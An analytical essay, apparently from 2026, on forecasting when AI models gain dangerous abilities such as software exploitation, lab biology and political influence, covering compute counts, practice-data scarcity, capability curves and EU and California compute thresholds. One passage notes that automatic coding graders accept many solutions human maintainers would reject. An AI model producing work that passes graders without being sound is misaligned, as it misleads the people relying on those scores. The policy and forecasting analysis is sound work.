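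Scarce data is a better explanation in biology, where much of the skill is manual and visual. The filtering experiments show that missing data can keep an ability from appearing, because the researchers removed the data themselves. But the short time available, the novices' inexperience with models and the models' errors could also explain the trial's result.

None of these evaluations tested skills for situations that nobody can replay, such as winning an election or running a war. The lack of published cases fits Patel's view that models will learn these skills slowly, but it could also be because nobody has found a way to test them.

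## Which count should a forecast of dangerous abilities use?

Before anyone can use a dangerous ability, a developer has to build a capable base model, somebody has to pay for it, the model has to acquire the ability, and the user has to make it work against a particular target. Each step has its own cost and its own count, so a forecaster who uses one count throughout will misjudge some of the steps.

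| Question | Count | What to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone build the base model? | Total | Chips, data and operations needed for training |
| Will someone pay for it? | Amortized | Income from everything the model does |
| How soon does the ability follow? | Marginal | Examples, practice and computation per success |
| Will it work against this target? | Local adaptation | What the attacker has to learn on site |

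The steps come roughly in order, so their times add up:

date of first use = date of the base model + time to acquire the ability + time to fit it to the target

Using the wrong count gives absurd answers. The total count implies that a model would need trillions of tokens to learn to write exploits, yet Anthropic's engineers had a working exploit after a single night. The search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000 on the marginal count, which many criminal gangs could have afforded in 2020, but no model at the time was capable of it.

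The people who pay for a dangerous ability are mostly not the people who would misuse it. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. No gang could raise that much, but it wouldn't need to, because customers who want help with code and letters already pay. Spread over a billion users, a $500 million pretraining bill comes to 50 cents each. A forecaster who rules out a hacking tool because nobody would spend $500 million on one will therefore miss the same ability when it arrives inside a programming assistant.

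### Three abilities compared

| | Attacking software | Laboratory biology | Winning political power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Exists | Exists | May exist |
| Who pays | Programming customers | Research customers, for written knowledge | Nobody can buy realistic practice |
| Time to acquire the ability | Overnight in some cases | Unknown | Unknown, possibly many years |
| Local adaptation | Little for common programs | Some for each laboratory | A great deal for each electorate |

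For software, most of the remaining uncertainty is about targets. An attacker can reuse one exploit on many machines, but breaking into a particular bank takes more work, since the bank has its own network and staff who watch for intruders. Indiscriminate attacks should therefore come before attacks on well-defended targets.

In biology, the uncertain step is from written knowledge to hands-on work, where models from mid-2025 gave novices no clear help. Practice is slow but repeatable, since a laboratory can start a hundred dishes of cells from the same stock on the same day. Someone with money and patience can therefore buy practical experience that isn't available in any text.

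Nobody can do the same for elections. All 435 seats in the US House of Representatives are up for election every two years. A company whose model advised one candidate in each race would get 435 results in one night. These would provide at most 435 bits of information, and in practice far fewer, because most seats are safe. The company would then have to wait two years for more results, and by then the voters, issues and opponents would have changed.

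If a learner has to see the result of one attempt before planning the next, then r rounds that each last a time τ take at least

r × τ

however many copies are running. Extra copies add attempts to each round without making the round any shorter. Suppose that each skill takes five rounds. At an hour a round, an exploit takes five hours. At two weeks a round, a laboratory technique takes ten weeks, and House elections take ten years. Nobody knows the real number of rounds, but the differences in τ are so large that the ranking would survive most guesses.

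Elections are also only one way to gain power. A group could use blackmail instead, and a model that can break into a rival's email might help with that even if it has no experience of campaigning. Forecasters should consider the easiest route to the harm, which may not require the scarce skill.

### The case for a long wait

Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that most abilities need real-world practice and will therefore come late. Reed disputes the belief that once AI can do AI research, an isolated data centre will soon master everything else.

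The argument starts from the unevenness of models' abilities. A model could outscore law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. Reed thinks models become good at whatever they practise, and points out that environment builders have an engineer spend a week fixing a single observed failure.

Reed adds that models have nothing to practise on for most tasks. A model that has read all the internet's advice about the card game *Dominion* can write convincing advice of its own, but that does not train it to win. Programming is the exception because a program is itself text. Reed compares other fields to programming in a world without the internet, where reaching today's standard might have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour.

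This argument is meant to rebut the usual reply that learning algorithms will become more efficient. Even a learner that needs a thousand times less data learns nothing if it has no data. In the terms used here, a small marginal count doesn't help if the few examples the learner needs do not exist.

Reed also does not think simulation can supply them. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known coding test, and coding is among the easiest fields to grade. An isolated laboratory would raise its scores without knowing whether the skill had improved. The essay takes its title from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

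Reed's other objection to simulation is more speculative. A simulated election has to include what voters will do, and the voters have not decided yet. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Reed argues that this information comes into existence only when people make real choices. Reed has had a similar experience with a twelve-hour board game, in which weeks of careful planning fail within about five minutes because the other players have their own plans.

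A developer might instead build an excellent learner and let it learn the rest after release. Reed doubts that an isolated laboratory could tell an excellent learner from a mediocre one without real problems to test them on.

Patel reaches a similar conclusion in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, but for a different reason. He thinks practice data for politics or business is scarce, which makes sample efficiency decisive, whereas Reed thinks the data is often missing, which makes sample efficiency irrelevant. A much better learning algorithm would solve the problem Patel describes, but it would not solve Reed's until somebody put the model to work.

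Reed admits that the claim about missing data is partly a guess. The argument is also about mastery of every field, and a model can do serious harm with much less. It does not apply to programming, so it offers little reassurance about hacking.

### Can anything replace the practice?

Developers are betting that general skill can make up for a lack of experience in a particular setting. Patel describes the boldest version of this hope, in which an AI dropped into Texas politics in 1948 could give better advice on winning the Senate seat than Lyndon Johnson, who won it. He treats whether an AI could do this as an open question.

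Johnson's example supports the developers more than it first appears to. He had stood in fewer than ten general elections by 1948, so he can't have learned politics mainly by running for office repeatedly. He had also spent decades reading people, trading favours and watching others succeed or fail. In people, general experience therefore replaces much of the specific practice. It is harder to say whether a model's training gives it anything similar.

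The best evidence that it might came four months after Reed's essay, when GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people. Unless OpenAI had trained it on very similar games, this counts against the idea that models are good only at what they have practised. But the result is weaker evidence about a campaign, which doesn't respond at once to every move as a grid game does.

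Copies of a model can also pool their experience. Reed accepts this and concludes that AI will learn most skills through wide deployment, so the disagreement is only about how long that takes. Where results arrive within days and customers agree to share them, a billion users could supply the practice quickly. Learning to manage political campaigns would take longer, because campaign managers are few and secretive and get results only every two years. An ability learned through deployment would at least develop in public, which gives more warning than one that appears in a closed laboratory.

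The most consequential reply is that AI may do the research that makes AI learn faster, which would lower the marginal count. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

How much this speeds things up depends on what else research needs. The evaluation organisation METR attributes 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50%, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments too. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

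progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computation^0.45

Ten times as much research labour on the same chips gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times the progress. Getting ten times the progress takes ten times as much labour and ten times as many chips. Automated researchers would therefore bring down the marginal count faster, but they would still have to wait for their experiments to run.

They might also find that better algorithms are a small part of the answer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public training methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models and methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. This favours Reed, since it suggests that progress depends heavily on the available data.

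But their runs used at most 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of what training a leading model takes, and many new methods help more at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical method that saves 10% in small runs and makes large ones four times as efficient. The experiment may therefore understate what algorithms have contributed. Davidson concludes that scale dependence weakens the case for runaway progress from software alone, though probably not by much.

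Reed's doubt about testing a learner in isolation seems too strong. A laboratory can hold back whole families of tasks, as the designers of ARC-AGI-3 did, and see which learner handles them best. Evolution shaped human learning before court cases or rocket companies existed, yet people learned to run both. A learner chosen for its performance on games and software might do less well on other kinds of tasks, but its designers would have some evidence of how it handles unfamiliar ones.

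### Opposite forecasts from the same gap

The discussion so far assumes that developers will keep improving roughly the methods they have now. Two writers who think those methods lack something fundamental draw opposite conclusions about risk from the gap in learning efficiency between people and machines.

According to Knoche, Yarrow Bouchard infers that general AI is not near, because nobody knows how to close the gap. Byrnes takes human learning as proof that a far better algorithm exists and could still be found. He guesses that AI matching people in both ability and speed could be trained from scratch and run on a single gaming graphics card. If so, progress could be slow for years and then very sudden, and needing thousands of chips would no longer limit who can build a model.

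Knoche first called these conclusions nearly opposite. Byrnes objected that they were "very compatible", and Knoche reworded the passage to say that the two agree about the missing ingredient but disagree about what it means for risk and timing.

Bouchard's and Byrnes's views are compatible because the gap in sample efficiency shows how much a discovery would change but almost nothing about when it will come. If the chance of finding the algorithm is 3% each year, the chance of finding it within a decade is 26%. Someone who accepts those figures can sound like Bouchard when stressing the 74% chance that it won't be found, or like Byrnes when stressing what would happen if it were. The two would disagree about the forecast only if they disagreed about the yearly chance, which measurements of sample efficiency do not help to estimate.

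Byrnes also says that he bases his expectation that general AI will need little computation more on estimates of how much computing the brain does than on sample efficiency. Knoche doubts the premise that both share. He expects most ways of closing the gap to take more computation than leading models use now, so the total count would still matter and a sudden breakthrough that needs little computation would be unlikely.

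### From biological anchors to capability curves

The best-known attempt to forecast AI from the cost of training it is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked how many operations it would take to train a model that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and when someone could afford them. Since no such model existed, Cotra based the estimates on biology.

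The lowest estimate counts one human lifetime. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, it does 10^24 in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The highest estimate counts the operations of the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history, about 10^41. Including evolution in the human total therefore raises it by a factor of 10^17. Cotra gave the lifetime estimate a weight of 5% and the evolution estimate 10%. Most of the remaining weight went to estimates in between, and the median date was around 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040.

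The estimates in between contain an early form of the argument from scarce practice. They multiply the number of training samples by a "horizon length", the time it takes to find out whether a change made the model better or worse. A task that takes a year to judge therefore needs about 30 million times as much training compute as one that takes a second, if the model has to learn the long task by trial and error. If it can learn short tasks and apply those skills to long ones, most of that compute is unnecessary. Cotra's range was so wide partly because nobody knew how far skills would carry over, which is still unknown for elections.

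Later forecasters mostly stopped estimating how much training it would take to produce intelligence and instead extended trends in what finished models can do. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods. Some predict test scores directly from release date or training computation, and others first predict a general measure of ability. They backtested each method by using it to predict results that were already known.

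A curve like this avoids the choice between counts, because a finished model's score already reflects its pretraining, its post-training and what it can learn from its input. But the score covers only tasks that somebody can set and mark repeatedly, so it has little to do with elections. The rate of progress can also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change came at about the time that developers turned to reinforcement learning.

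The trend in pretraining loss has changed more sharply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been badly wrong within months.

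OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the figures to suggest that developers use loss to pace themselves, each agreeing not to pass a certain level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Loss therefore covers P but not S.

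| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The figures come from Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The first three models have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates the minimum a model can do, but not the maximum. Loss is therefore a fair guide to the base model but a poor guide to how soon an ability will follow.

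### Where the law draws its lines

Legislators have mostly chosen the total count. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced once its cumulative training passes 10^25 operations, and then imposes extra safety duties on its provider. The provider can dispute this presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations if it is just as capable. The FAQ predates the May 2026 changes, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) attributes to practical problems such as missing technical standards. Enforcement began in August 2026.

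California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 computing operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that figure includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law puts heavier duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes.

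In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties, for the modification only, if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), this test does not apply to the original developer. If the company can't find out the original figure for one of the most advanced models, it uses a third of 10^25 operations instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar rule. An analysis for the California State Assembly gives the bill's threshold for fine-tuned models as 3 × 10^25 operations, or 30% of its main threshold.

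A third is about 600 times the further training that roughly undid the filtering of dangerous biology in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues. The rule spares ordinary businesses paperwork, as the Commission intends, but it also misses training that could restore a dangerous ability. None of these thresholds counts the computation used to run a model, which was nearly the whole cost of the attack on HAWK.

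The best defence of the thresholds is that they apply to building the base model, a step regulators can act on. A training run of 10^25 operations needs a large cluster and months of planning. Regulators can hear about it early, because the EU requires developers to notify them within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. They can't expect notice of a $20,000 search for software flaws.

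That defence works only if dangerous models exceed the threshold, and Kaplan's post of December 2026 casts doubt on whether they exceed California's. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports an Anthropic clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, replying on the same page, guesses that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10^26 operations.

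Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss strong models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had supported that threshold in California as a starting point, but since June it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently.

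The investor David Sacks objects that a 10^25 threshold in a federal bill drafted by Anthropic would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is probably right, because more small firms will cross a fixed threshold as hardware gets cheaper. Meanwhile, better algorithms will let more capable models stay below it. No single threshold can solve both problems, because exempting the small firms means raising it and covering the capable models means lowering it.
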